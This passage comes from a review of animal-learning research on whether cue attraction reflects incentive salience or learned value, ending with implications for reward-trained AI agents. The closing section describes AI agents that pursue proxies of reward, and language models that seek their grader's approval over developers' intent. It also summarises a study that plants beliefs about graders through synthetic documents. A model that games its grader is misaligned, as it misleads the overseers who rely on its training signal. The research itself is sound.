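With a stored value of 0.9 and κ = 3, the pull is 2.7. With no light and no stored value, it is 0. Zhang and colleagues also multiply the stored value by κ in their simulations, so the two sides would be using the same equation here. Critics who accepted it could no longer equate 'wanting' with $V$, because the pull triples while $V$ stays at 0.9.

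Reward-specific values lead to the same result if dopamine sets the weight on the stored sugar value, as Millidge and colleagues suggest. A defender of model-based value would have to say that amphetamine makes the rat overestimate sugar. Wyvell and Berridge's transfer tests can't rule this out, because the rats got no sugar during the tests that could have corrected the mistake.

### When the drug exposure is in the past

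Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction is mainly about sensitization, which should strengthen a cue's pull long after the drug has left the body. According to Zhang and colleagues, Wyvell and Berridge found this in a follow-up to the transfer experiment. Rats that had received binges of amphetamine weeks earlier pressed in larger bursts during a sugar cue, again starting with the cue's first presentations.

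Sensitization can also improve learning, so the order of events is especially important. In *Enhanced appetitive conditioning following repeated pretreatment with d-amphetamine*, rats received 2 mg/kg of amphetamine a day for five days and began training with a sugar cue 11 days later. They learned to respond to the cue faster than rats given saline, but the two groups responded alike to a stimulus that signalled the absence of sugar. A stronger response to the cue in rats sensitized before training may therefore reflect a higher learned value. To isolate an effect on 'wanting', experimenters have to sensitize the rats after training and test them before any more sugar follows the cue.

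Repeated drug exposure may also change how learned values control behaviour. *Repeated Cocaine Exposure Facilitates the Expression of Incentive Motivation* reports that cocaine increased the effect of a food cue on effort and made rats' pursuit of food more habitual. These changes appeared between 15 and 22 days after the last dose. A habitual rat is slow to adjust when food loses its value. The stronger cue effect could therefore come from amplified 'wanting', or from cached values controlling more of the rat's behaviour. The second explanation would be easier to reject if cocaine also increased the cue's effect in rats that still adjusted their actions to the food's current value.

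Sensitization to one drug can affect motivation for other rewards. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* reviews studies in which researchers gave animals morphine or heroin and later tested their motivation for food. This motivation sometimes fell during withdrawal. After longer abstinence it usually rose, especially for very palatable food, though some studies found no increase.

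The animals learned nothing about food from the morphine, so a learned value for food doesn't readily explain these changes. But an animal that eats the food during testing can quickly learn the food's value in the animal's new condition. The transfer tests are better evidence because the animals get no reward during them.

### Two cues before the sugar

Amy Tindell and colleagues (2005) tried to separate 'wanting' from prediction by recording neurons in the ventral pallidum. They trained rats with a sequence of two cues followed by sugar. According to the κ model, extra dopamine activity should strengthen the second cue's pull far more than the first's.

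After this training, the experimenters sensitized some of the rats with repeated large doses of amphetamine and waited a month. They then recorded the neurons' responses on different days, with and without a fresh dose of the drug.

Firing rates differ greatly between neurons, so the researchers compared each neuron's three responses with one another. Let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the changes in its firing for the first cue, the second cue and the sugar. Their method places the neuron on a circle, and up to a common scale its coordinates can be written as

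$$u = y - \frac{x+z}{2}, \qquad v = \frac{\sqrt{3}}{2}(x - z)$$

The angle of the point $(u, v)$ shows what the neuron responds to most. Angles from −60° to 60° indicate the second cue, those from 60° to 180° the first cue, and those from 180° to 300° the sugar. The table shows how the angle changes for an invented neuron.

| Neuron's responses | First cue | Second cue | Sugar | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
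| Before the drug | 10 | 6 | 2 | 90° |
| Every response doubles | 20 | 12 | 4 | 90° |
| Response to second cue rises | 10 | 14 | 2 | 41° |
| Response to first cue falls | 4 | 6 | 2 | 30° |

The angle stays the same if every response doubles or rises by the same amount, so a general increase in excitability can't explain a rotation towards the second cue. But either a weaker response to the first cue or a stronger response to the second can cause that rotation, so interpreting the angle also requires the firing rates.

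Normally, the neurons responded most to the first cue. Amphetamine or sensitization shifted the average response towards the second cue, and both together shifted it further. Zhang and colleagues report that the response to the second cue was already higher the first few times the cue was presented in the new condition, while the response to sugar did not change.

The first presentations also matter because a shift that developed only after several tastes of sugar would be consistent with a change in cached value. If amphetamine made the sugar seem better, ordinary learning would raise the cached value of the second cue before that of the first, because the increase passes back one step at a time.

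#### Whether the second cue isolates 'wanting'

This shift can be read as increased 'wanting' only if prediction peaks at the first cue and 'wanting' at the second, which Zhang and colleagues acknowledge is an assumption. They support it by reporting that the rats poked their noses into the sugar dish much more during the second cue. But a rat that simply knew when sugar was due would also go to the dish then.

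Still, a cached account doesn't easily explain the shift. After training, the first cue predicts the second, so the second should cause almost no prediction error, and tripling that error would still leave it close to zero. If the neurons instead signal value, a drug that multiplies all values by the same factor wouldn't change the angle.

The drug might, however, have made the second cue less predictable. If amphetamine disturbed the rats' sense of time, the second cue would seem to arrive at the wrong moment, which would cause a new prediction error. Experimenters could check this by varying the interval between the cues in undrugged rats. If uncertain timing alone shifted firing towards the second cue, the shift under amphetamine would be much weaker evidence for 'wanting'.

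Smith, Berridge and Aldridge (2011) used a similar sequence in *Disentangling pleasure from incentive salience and learning signals in brain reward circuitry* and injected drugs directly into the nucleus accumbens. Both amphetamine and a drug that stimulates opioid receptors increased firing to the second cue but not the first. This fits the κ model closely, because the model leaves the first cue's pull unchanged.

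The amphetamine result is better evidence than the opioid result that something amplifies a cue's pull separately from the outcome's worth. The opioid drug also increased 'liking' for the sugar, so a model-based prediction one step ahead could have raised the second cue's value because the sugar would taste better. A prediction further ahead should have raised the first cue's value too. Amphetamine did not increase 'liking', so even an accurate one-step prediction would not raise the second cue's value.

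This argument depends on the assumption that firing in the ventral pallidum measures pull. *Ventral pallidal encoding of reward-seeking behavior depends on the underlying associative structure* concludes that what these neurons encode varies with the associations an animal has learned in a task. A burst of firing that tracks motivation in one procedure may therefore reflect something else in another. A behavioural test that lets rats work to produce either cue alone would help. Amphetamine should make them work harder for the second cue, with little change for the first.

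### Rats drawn to a rod that shocks them

In all these experiments the cue predicts something good, so the extra pull could come from amplifying a positive learned value. An object that only causes pain has no positive learned value to amplify.

In the relevant experiments, researchers stimulated the central amygdala, a brain region involved in both reward and fear. Mahler and Berridge (2009), in *Which Cue to "Want?"*, found that stimulating opioid receptors there makes rats more strongly attracted to the reward cue they already favour. Shelley Warlow and colleagues (2020) used light to activate neurons in the same region whenever rats encountered a particular target. The target was sugar for some rats, cocaine for others, and for a third group a rod that gave a painful shock when touched.

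The first two groups pursued the reward that came with the stimulation almost exclusively. The third group kept returning to the rod and shocking themselves, and cues associated with the shocks also became attractive. The stimulation activated the wider reward circuitry that receives dopamine, but it did not manipulate dopamine directly, so the experiment can't show that dopamine alone would have this effect.

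#### Did the stimulation teach the rats a new value?

If the stimulation was itself rewarding, it could have given the rod a positive stored value despite the shocks.

Three results count against this simple version. In 2014, Mike Robinson, Warlow and Berridge found that rats would not work for stimulation of the central amygdala alone, though they should have if it had a fixed positive value. In the 2020 study, pairing the stimulation with harmless stimuli did not make those stimuli attractive. And when the researchers stimulated rats that were learning that a cue predicted an unavoidable shock, the rats became more defensive. If the stimulation were simply rewarding, it should have made the cue less frightening.

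The increase in defensive behaviour also makes it unlikely that the stimulation just numbed the pain. Numbness might explain why a rat stopped avoiding the rod, but not why it sought the rod out.

A more flexible learning signal could still explain the results. Rats tend to investigate new objects and often freeze when a shock is unavoidable. If the stimulation strengthened whatever response the rat was already making, it could teach one rat to approach the rod and another to fear the cue. The rats could have learned this way each time they encountered the rod, because the stimulation accompanied those encounters.

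The κ model doesn't explain the pattern well either. Its multiplicative form fits the greater fear but not the attraction to the rod, and its additive form fits only the attraction. To explain both, the model would need a rule, fixed in advance, for when the same stimulation multiplies a value and when it adds to it.

A better test would be to stimulate rats only after they had learned to avoid the rod, while it was in view but out of reach. If the rats immediately tried to reach it, neither a reward from earlier stimulation nor a strengthened habit of touching the rod could explain why.

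The rats had felt the shocks many times and still went back to the rod, so a target's pull does not always match an accurate prediction of how good it will be. The existing results don't show whether the stimulation created the attraction afresh at each encounter or gradually built up a false value for the rod.

### Dopamine drugs in people

Unlike rats, people can report what they want or expect, but most of the relevant human studies reduce dopamine's effect instead of raising it. Weber and colleagues (2016) gave healthy volunteers either a placebo or 400 mg of amisulpride, which blocks some dopamine receptors. In a transfer task, amisulpride reduced the extra responding that reward cues triggered. This agrees with Dickinson's results in rats.

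Korb and colleagues (2020) gave 131 volunteers either amisulpride, the opioid-receptor blocker naltrexone, or a placebo. The volunteers could then squeeze a handgrip to earn food or a pleasant touch. Amisulpride reduced their physical effort while they anticipated the reward, but it did not change their ratings of how much they wanted or liked it.

Incentive salience predicts this kind of separation, but several other explanations remain. Naltrexone also reduced effort, so the effect was not specific to dopamine. Amisulpride might have made squeezing feel harder without changing the pull of the reward. A rating of wanting is not quite a rating of expected pleasure, and neither rating would detect an unconscious learned value. The 2003 cached model can also explain the reduced effort.

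Rutledge and colleagues (2015) gave volunteers L-DOPA, a drug the brain converts into dopamine, and had them choose between a certain amount of money and a gamble. L-DOPA made them gamble more when they could win money but not when they could only lose it. A model in which the drug increased a direct attraction to possible gains explained their choices better than one in which it changed how they valued risk. All the amounts were displayed, so the volunteers didn't have to learn what each option was worth. But the task contained no trained cue, so it can't show whether L-DOPA would strengthen a cue's pull. Experimenters could test that by training people with a cue for food, giving them L-DOPA, and measuring both their effort and their expectations when the cue first reappears.

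## Does a cue's pull follow what the animal predicts?

If a cue's pull is just a prediction of reward, two animals that predict the same reward equally well should be equally attracted to the cue. The cue should also lose its pull when the reward becomes worthless, either immediately or after the animal tastes the reward again. Experiments on rats contradict the first expectation and give mixed results on the second.

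### Equal learning, unequal attraction

Flagel, Clark and colleagues studied two lines of rats in *A selective role for dopamine in stimulus–reward learning* (2011), one bred to move around a lot in an unfamiliar place and the other to move little. By the twentieth generation, the active rats consistently became sign-trackers and the inactive ones goal-trackers.

In the standard lever procedure, the two lines learned their different responses at about the same rate. The number of contacts rose slightly differently (p = 0.08), but response times fell similarly (p = 0.34). Later, the rats could poke their noses into a hole to make the lever appear briefly without food. Both lines did this more than control rats, so the goal-trackers also found the lever somewhat desirable, but the effect was larger in the sign-trackers.

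Flagel and colleagues also measured dopamine release in the core of the nucleus accumbens over six days of training, in five rats from each line. In sign-trackers, release at the lever grew and release at the food shrank, as a prediction error should. In goal-trackers, release at the lever did not grow reliably, and release at the food stayed about the same. Eleven rats from ordinary stock showed the same two patterns, so selective breeding doesn't explain them. If dopamine release at the lever reflected only how well a rat predicted food, it should have grown equally in both groups.

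In another experiment, the rats received flupenthixol, a drug that blocks dopamine receptors, before each of seven training sessions. Neither line showed much of its usual response under the drug. In an eighth session without the drug, goal-trackers went to the tray as readily as rats that had never received it, but sign-trackers still ignored the lever. Flagel and colleagues conclude that rats need dopamine to learn to be attracted to a cue, but not to learn what it predicts.

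This is a problem for the view that all reward predictions are learned through dopamine. It is also awkward for the view that the brain computes 'wanting' afresh. On that view, if the sign-trackers had learned under the drug that the lever predicted food, the lever should have attracted them as soon as their dopamine was working normally. They may not have learned the prediction, since they didn't go to the tray either. If they did learn it, the lever's attraction depended on something that dopamine had to store during training.

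In *The role of dopamine in the accumbens core* (2012), Saunders and Robinson injected the same drug directly into the accumbens core after rats had finished learning. In 42 rats, the two higher doses made approaches to the lever less likely without changing how likely the rats were to go to the food cup. The researchers then gave the drug to 11 more sign-trackers and waited 35 minutes for it to take full effect before testing them. Approach to the lever was already at its weakest on the first trial. If the drug had worked by lowering the lever's stored value, approach should have declined over several trials, as it does in extinction.

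McClure and colleagues' cached model allows the drug to have an immediate effect, because its drug term acts on choice as well as learning. But that term weakens every action that depends on the dopamine signal, so the model needs a separate process to explain why the rats still went to the food cup.

Other manipulations of dopamine have less consistent effects. According to the 2026 review *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty*, silencing dopamine neurons with light during the cue prevents animals from learning to sign-track but not from learning to goal-track. However, in *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons Impairs Instrumental Learning* (2015), animals learned to sign-track normally even though their dopamine neurons lacked NMDA receptors, which help these neurons fire in bursts. Sign-tracking may need some dopamine activity at the cue, but not full-strength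 bursts.

### Two learning systems instead of 'wanting'

Florian Lesaint and colleagues tried to explain these differences with ordinary learned values in *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (2014). Their simulated rats have two learning systems. One is a planner that learns what follows each action. The other learns a cached value for each object, such as the lever or the tray, instead of for the whole situation. The rat scores each possible action by

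$$P = (1-\omega)A + \omega V$$

and usually takes the action with the highest score. Here $A$ compares the action with the best available plan, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. $V$ is the cached value of the object that the action is directed at, and $\omega$ sets how much that value counts.

Suppose the lever has a cached value of 0.9. The tray's cached value is only 0.5, because it stays in the cage between trials and the rat often finds it empty. In the planner, the tray scores higher because the food will arrive there, and the detour to the lever scores −0.1.

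| ω | Score for going to the lever | Score for going to the tray |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The rat with the low ω goes to the tray and the rat with the high ω goes to the lever, although both have learned the same things.

The tray's lower value also explains the dopamine recordings. A goal-tracker at the tray expects less than it gets, so the food produces a prediction error on every trial. For a sign-tracker, the lever gradually takes on the food's full value, so the food stops being a surprise. Flupenthixol blocks the errors that build cached values but doesn't affect the planner's learning, so simulated goal-trackers learn under the drug and simulated sign-trackers don't.

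The model predicts effects beyond the data used to build it. Shorter gaps between trials would give rats less time to find the tray empty, so the tray should keep more of its value, more rats should goal-track, and the food should produce less dopamine in goal-trackers. Removing the tray between trials should eliminate the dopamine response to food.

#### Does the model make incentive salience unnecessary?

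The model explains why a rat approaches an object even when doing so is useless, which the account of McClure and colleagues does not. The rat learns a value for the object itself, and that value gives it a reason to approach. Lesaint and colleagues describe incentive salience as a learned bonus of this kind.

However, two simulated rats can store the same value for the lever and still differ in how strongly it attracts them, because the attraction depends on $\omega V$, not on $V$ alone. A critic who adopts the model can therefore no longer say that 'wanting' is the cached value. The remaining disagreement is about what ω is. In the model it is a fixed trait of each rat, whereas κ changes with bodily state and drugs. Lesaint and colleagues leave open what ω corresponds to in the brain. One candidate is the sensitivity of dopamine D2 receptors, which predicted sign-tracking but not goal-tracking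 in *Dopamine receptor sensitivity and Pavlovian conditioned approach* (2025).

A fixed ω can't explain Saunders and Robinson's result. The model represents a drug in the accumbens core as a change in learning, so the simulated rats have to relearn before they stop approaching the lever. Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge this. They tried a version in which the drug multiplied the prediction error, but this only slowed the learning of sign-tracking, whereas the real drug prevented it. If the drug could lower ω directly, the effect would be immediate, but ω would then behave much like κ.

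The differences in approach alone don't require either parameter, because Lesaint and colleagues found that three other combinations of learning systems also reproduced them. But none of the three could reproduce all the other results as well, which included the dopamine recordings, the drug effects and the way rats nibble both the lever and the tray. In the model in *Individual variation in the vigor and form of Pavlovian conditioned responses* (Honey, Dwyer and Iliescu, 2020), how noticeable the cue is to an animal, relative to the reward, influences whether learning appears as behaviour directed at the cue or at the reward. An animal could therefore sign-track because the lever was especially noticeable to it, without any separate motivational process.

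### Cues that keep their pull after devaluation

Under the two-system model, if sugar starts to make a rat ill, the planner should lower the tray's value, but the lever's cached value should stay the same until the rat encounters the lever and the sugar together again. Incentive salience theory seems to predict that the lever's pull will drop without another pairing. Meyer and colleagues describe sign-tracking as the product of a cue's acquired value and the animal's physiological drive, so a lever for an unwanted food should have little pull.

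In Holland's 2004 experiment, devaluing the food reduced the visits a cue prompted to the food dish but not the same cue's effect on lever-pressing, so a single number for the food's predicted worth can't have controlled both responses. Dayan and Berridge attribute the persistent effect on lever-pressing to a "defocused" prediction of the food.

A simpler explanation is that the cue reminded the rats of the food, and the food reminded them of the lever that used to produce it. This reminder could raise pressing whether or not the rats still wanted the food. The result therefore shows that the cue still affected behaviour, but it doesn't clearly show that the cue kept its motivational pull. Approach to a lever that has never earned anything is better evidence of that pull, because the rats have no rewarded action to be reminded of.

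#### Conflicting results on sign-tracking

Morrison, Bamkole and Nicola (2015), in *Sign Tracking, but Not Goal Tracking, is Resistant to Outcome Devaluation*, trained 48 rats with a lever that predicted sugar water. They then let half the rats drink sugar water in their home cages and immediately injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill. The other rats got the same drink and injection, but a day apart. All the rats then saw the lever without sugar water.

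The rats with the aversion pressed the lever more than they had during training and tended to visit the food cup less. This shift from the cup to the lever was significantly larger than in the other group. Almost all of it came from rats that had mostly been goal-trackers. Neither response changed in rats that had been more drawn to the lever. *Increased Goal Tracking in Adolescent Rats Is Goal-Directed and Not Habit-Like* (2020) also found that devaluation reduced goal-tracking but not sign-tracking in adult rats.

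The lever kept attracting rats that would later barely touch the sugar water, which is some of the best evidence for a cached value, and Morrison and colleagues interpret it that way. But they divided their rats at the median, and few rats strongly preferred the lever, so many of those they called sign-trackers would have counted as goal-trackers or intermediates in other laboratories.

Where the rats acquired the aversion may also matter. They got ill in their home cages and later refused the sugar water there. Goal-trackers evidently carried the aversion over to the training cage, since they visited the cup less. But nothing the sign-trackers did in the training cage showed that they remembered the aversion there. The lever may have stayed attractive to them because they hadn't connected the illness with this cage, rather than because its value was cached.

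Later work supports this possibility. In *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens* (2023), the experimenters made rats ill four or five times in the cage used for testing. Both sign-tracking and goal-tracking then fell sharply. The paper also cites a study in which an aversion acquired in the test cage reduced sign-tracking but one acquired elsewhere did not. Morrison and colleagues mention an older experiment in which Cleland and Davey used two levers and two rewards, and repeatedly switched which lever predicted which reward. Devaluation reduced lever pressing there too.

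The cached account cannot easily explain these findings if the rats didn't see the lever while acquiring the aversion. Illness in the test cage might have made the rats dislike the whole cage and respond less to everything in it. An experimenter could test this by devaluing only one of two foods, each with its own lever, since a general dislike of the cage should weaken the pull of both levers.

The persistence may also be a trait of certain rats rather than a feature of approach to a lever. In *Individual variability in behavioral flexibility predicts sign-tracking tendency* (2015), experimenters devalued a food that a light predicted, then used the lever procedure to identify the sign-trackers. The future sign-trackers had learned to avoid the food as well as the other rats. But when the light came on, they kept going to the food cup, while the others went less. Sign-trackers seem less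 able to use an outcome's reduced value to guide any response to its cue.

Keefer, Bacharach and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Limited and Extended Pavlovian Training on Devaluation Sensitivity*, note that goal-trackers direct more of their behaviour at the lever as training continues. A rat's classification, and perhaps its sensitivity to devaluation, may therefore depend on how much training it has had when it is tested.

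#### When two measures of motivation disagree

Brenes and Schwarting (2014), in *Attribution and Expression of Incentive Salience Are Differentially Signaled by Ultrasonic Vocalizations*, measured the high-pitched calls that rats make in rewarding situations. A tone told 20 hungry rats that their daily meal was coming. After a week the rats had free access to food at home, and they stopped approaching or eating the meal. But they called more than before, about four times as much at the peak.

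The calls might mean that the cues still aroused the rats after the food had lost its appeal. However, the share of calls that came during the tone fell, which means much of the increase wasn't a response to the tone. Brenes and Schwarting point out that hungry rats spend their time foraging, which may suppress calling. If both measures reflected 'wanting', κ estimated from the calls would have to rise, while κ estimated from approach would have to fall almost to zero. Incentive salience theorists would therefore need to choose the measure before the experiment.

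What people say they want could serve as a third measure. In the human transfer task with chocolate and popcorn, an experimenter could let people eat popcorn until they said they wanted no more, then show them the image that predicts it. If the image made them press more for popcorn, its effect would be separate from their stated desire. But the image might just remind people which button goes with popcorn. A cue that also increased effort for a different food would be stronger evidence of a motivational pull.

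### Why some actions wait for retasting

Instrumental actions also do not always change when an outcome's worth changes. In Dickinson and Balleine's experiment, rats learned while hungry to press a lever for sugar water. When they were later thirsty, they favoured that lever only if they had drunk sugar water while thirsty before the training, in sessions with no lever.

A single cached value for the lever can't explain this, since these rats had never pressed it while thirsty. They must have connected the lever with sugar water, and sugar water with its worth to them when thirsty. They seem to have had a model that lacked one piece of information, so the need for retasting is not a sign that they relied on cached values.

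Dickinson has described a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. After eating watermelon one afternoon, Dickinson drank too much wine and was sick that evening. The next morning Dickinson went looking for more watermelon, first felt nauseous on seeing it on the stalls, and gagged on tasting it. The aversion had already formed, but it did not affect the decision to look for the fruit.

In Balleine's 1992 experiment, rats that had trained while hungry kept pressing the lever when they were full, but seldom opened the flap to the food. There are three main explanations for why the rats behaved differently close to the food.

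One explanation is that the two responses are motivated differently. Dickinson and Balleine hold that an animal must learn by experience what an outcome is worth before that value can guide an instrumental action. Opening the flap may be closer to a Pavlovian approach response, which bodily state affects directly. Drug experiments support such a division. Dayan and Berridge report that rats learn normally from retasting when a drug blocks their dopamine receptors, although the same kind of drug reduces the motivating effect of a food cue.

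The second explanation is distance, since a prediction of the food's taste may be strong at the flap and weak at the lever. A 1995 study found that retasting mattered little for actions with almost immediate results and more for earlier ones. An experimenter could separate the effect of distance from that of response type by having each lever press send the food straight into the rat's mouth. Pressing should then change without retasting if distance is the cause, but not if instrumental actions always depend on experience of the outcome.

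Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed a third explanation in 2005: until the animal has tasted the outcome, the planner's estimate of its new worth is too uncertain to override a cached habit. If so, rats with very little training should adjust their pressing without retasting, because their habit is still weak and unreliable.

Uncertainty alone can't easily explain the sodium experiments, because the rats approached the salt lever at once even though they had never been in that bodily state before. Dayan and Berridge suggest that a Pavlovian prediction may be less uncertain because it doesn't depend on whether an action produces the outcome. But the sugar lever in Morrison and colleagues' experiment kept its attraction even though it was also a Pavlovian cue.

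### Dopamine release before and after a meal

Robke and colleagues similarly found that, after a meal of pellets, the dopamine response to a tone that predicted pellets fell without any new pairing of the two, but the response to the pellets themselves did not. Two more pairings then restored the response to the tone.

None of the simple accounts predicts this combination. A cached value for the tone should have stayed the same until the rats ate another pellet. If satiety lowered κ for food, it should have reduced the response to the pellet as well as to the tone. And a planner should have kept the response to the tone low.

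The dopamine response to food may depend on when the rats eat. In earlier work by the same group, food produced less dopamine when the rats had eaten before the session began. Robke and colleagues speculate that an unexpected pellet at the start of a session, unlike a later one, also signals how good the whole session will be.

The experiment doesn't show whether the tone's pull fell along with the dopamine. Robke and colleagues tested motivation in eight other rats, which pressed a lever less for pellets after either meal. Lesaint and colleagues also point out that a tone gives rats nothing to approach, so they go to the food dish. The tone still produced much more dopamine than another tone that never brought food. A cue can therefore produce a strong dopamine response in animals that approach only the dish, so it is risky to treat that response as a measure of the cue's own attraction.

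### Predicting both change and persistence

It is tempting to explain the mixed results by saying that a cue's pull combines a cached value with a freshly computed one. Suppose that a share $w$ of the pull comes from the outcome's current worth and the rest from the cached value:

$$\text{pull} = w \times \text{current worth} + (1-w) \times \text{cached value}$$

The salt lever had a cached value of about −1, and salt was worth about 1 to the rats once they needed sodium. The lever's pull is then $2w - 1$, so it becomes attractive only if $w$ is above 0.5. The sugar lever had a cached value of 1. Even if illness only reduced the sugar's current worth to 0, the lever's pull would fall to $1 - w$. With $w$ above 0.5, the lever should lose more than half its pull, but sign-trackers in Morrison and colleagues' experiment pressed it as much as before, so no single weight fits both experiments.

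A theory that predicts instant change can accommodate persistence only if it specifies beforehand what sets the weight. Dayan and Berridge's suggestion that bodily states revalue cues more readily than learned aversions do would be one such rule. It fits the results for the salt lever and the home-cage aversions. But *Excitatory and Inhibitory Signaling in the Nucleus Accumbens* reports that filling rats up on a particular food reduces goal-tracking but not sign-tracking, while repeated illness in the test cage reduces both. The rule therefore fails for both bodily states and learned aversions unless it also accounts for how strong the change is and where the animal experiences it.

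Another possible rule is that only needs with an innate mechanism, such as the need for sodium, can change a lever's pull at once. This fits the salt and satiety results better, but it doesn't explain why repeated illness in the test cage reduced sign-tracking. It would also greatly narrow the claim that 'wanting' depends on current bodily state, because hunger would often leave a food lever's pull unchanged. Critics also need a rule they could have used to predict, before the rats were tested, that the sugar lever's value would be cached and the salt lever's value model-based.

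Researchers could test these rules in one group of sign-trackers, with one lever for salt and two for different sweet foods. They would make the rats ill after one of the foods, in the test cage but with the levers out of sight, and later deplete their sodium. The rule about bodily states predicts that the salt lever will become attractive while both food levers keep their pull. A planner with accurate information should also be drawn to the salt lever, but should turn away from the lever for the food paired with illness. If every lever has only a cached value, each should have the same pull as before when it first reappears.

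## What the dispute implies for reading the motives of agents trained by reward

A rat may run to a lever during training because of a cached value, a prediction of food, or incentive salience separate from both, and the running alone doesn't show which. Developers who train artificial agents by reward have a similar problem. They wrote the learning rule and can inspect every number in the trained network, but usually can't tell from those numbers what the agent is pursuing.

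Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite a well-known example. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead. The coin had always been at the right-hand end of the level, so the difference didn't show during training. Several things could make an agent run right:

- It may have a stored action tendency, such as running right whenever the way is clear. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes a similar example, an AI that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view.
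- It may be planning, because it predicts that the coin lies ahead and that collecting it brings reward.
- It may be attracted to something that merely accompanied the reward, such as the wall at the end of the level.

An agent drawn to the wall resembles a sign-tracking rat, but only by analogy. A high learned value for the wall would be enough to explain the agent's behavior.

Training can also strengthen features of behaviour that earn nothing themselves. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology, to the training of language models. In its simplest form, the average level of a trait $z$ changes by

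$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w}$$

where $w$ is how strongly selection favours each case. Suppose a model gives ten answers, of which five are correct. Four of the correct answers and one of the incorrect ones contain a joke. The covariance is $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$, and dividing by the average $w$ of 0.5 gives 0.3. If training keeps only the correct answers, the share with jokes therefore rises from 50 to 80 per cent, although no reward depended on jokes.

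In the paper's simulation, reward depended only on a hidden quality of each action. During training, a trait positively correlated with this quality became more common, and a negatively correlated trait became rarer. A developer who saw the first trait become more common might wrongly conclude that the agent was pursuing it.

### Many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to work out an agent's reward function from its behaviour, usually assuming that the agent acts as well as it can. Even perfect observation doesn't narrow the possibilities to a single reward function. For example, a reward function of 0 everywhere fits anything the agent does, because it makes all behaviour equally good.

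Less trivial reward functions also fit the agent's behavior in the coin game. Suppose the coin is worth $w$ to the agent and reaching the wall is worth $1 - w$. As long as the coin lies at the wall, running right brings a total of 1 for any $w$, so infinitely many reward functions fit. If a researcher moves the coin to the left end, as far from the agent as the wall is, the agent should go left if $w$ is above 0.5 and right if it is below.

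Some reward functions remain indistinguishable even after such a change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that one can give every situation $x$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(x)$ and add

$$\gamma\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

to the reward for each move from $x$ to $x'$ without changing which behaviour is best. Over a whole sequence of moves, what the agent gains on entering a situation cancels what it loses on leaving:

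$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\right] = -\Phi(x_0)$$

This holds when the numbers are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every course of action.

For example, a robot can go through a red room to a battery worth 1, or through a blue room to a battery worth 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the red route is worth 0.9 and the blue route 0.45. If $\Phi$ is 2 for the red room and 0 everywhere else, entering the red room brings a bonus of $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$. Leaving it one step later brings a penalty of 2, which discounting reduces to 1.8. The bonus and penalty cancel, so the routes are still worth 0.9 and 0.45.

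An observer therefore can't tell whether the robot finds the red room rewarding and leaving it punishing, or cares only about batteries. Rearranging the rooms wouldn't help, because the proof doesn't depend on which situations lead to which. But the observer doesn't need to know which is true to predict where the robot will go. The case of the coin and the wall is different, because the agent's behaviour depends on $w$ as soon as the coin and the wall are apart.

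Inverse reinforcement learning also assumes that the agent has a reward function. If the agent runs right only because of a stored action tendency, the method will still find reward functions that fit its behavior, though the agent doesn't represent or pursue any of them.

### Changing an outcome's worth without further training

Experimenters can test revaluation more strictly in an artificial agent than in any rat, because they can freeze the agent's network and rule out new learning completely.

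Suppose pressing a left button brings a red block one step later, and pressing a right button brings a blue one. During training the red block is worth 1 and the blue block 0.5, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the buttons are worth 0.9 and 0.45. The experimenter then freezes the network, makes the red block worth −1, and lets the agent choose.

An agent with one cached value for each button fails by design. Its stored values are still 0.9 and 0.45, and it cannot observe anything that shows they are out of date, so it would keep pressing the left button forever.

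A planner may also fail, depending on how it evaluates the outcomes it imagines. In 2020 Steven Byrnes and a reader of his blog discussed two DeepMind game-playing programs that illustrate the difference. AlphaZero can apply the true rules for winning to any position it imagines, so a planner like it would take account of the red block's new worth at once. MuZero learns to predict rewards from those it has received, so a planner like it would still predict a reward of 1 for the red block. It would correctly predict which block was coming, but it would have to receive the new reward before its reward prediction changed, much as the rats had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they favoured the lever for it.

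Some agents receive their current goal as an input. The agent in the example could store how much of each block to expect after each button and receive the blocks' current worth as two numbers, $g_{\text{red}}$ and $g_{\text{blue}}$. It would value the left button at $0.9\,g_{\text{red}}$ and the right one at $0.9\,g_{\text{blue}}$. When $g_{\text{red}}$ changes from 1 to −1, the left button's value immediately falls to −0.9, and the agent presses the right button.

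This agent passes the test without any separate 'wanting'. The calculation is the same as in Reward Bases, with the goal input in place of bodily need. Engineers can also train a network to make such calculations instead of building them in, but the training then has to include different goals. If $g_{\text{red}}$ had been 1 throughout training, nothing would have taught the network what that input means, and its behavior might not change when the input did.

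Passing the test therefore shows that an agent can combine what it learned with an outcome's new worth. Evidence for something like 'wanting' would require an agent to pursue an outcome more while its prediction of the outcome's worth stayed the same. Even then, a researcher would have to rule out a stored action tendency as the cause.

### Teaching a language model what its grader rewards

During training, a grader scores a language model's outputs, often automatically. A model might learn to do what its users or developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues call the second tendency reward-seeking. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, the two look identical.

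To separate them, the researchers changed what models had learned about their graders. They wrote descriptions of fictional worlds in which the grader favours one style of computer code and another party favours the opposite style. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The researchers then trained one copy of the tested model on documents describing both parties' preferences, and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. No document showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

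Both parties had to appear because, in early trials, models that had read about only one party's preference often inferred that the others shared it. A model might then follow the grader's style because it assumed users wanted it too.

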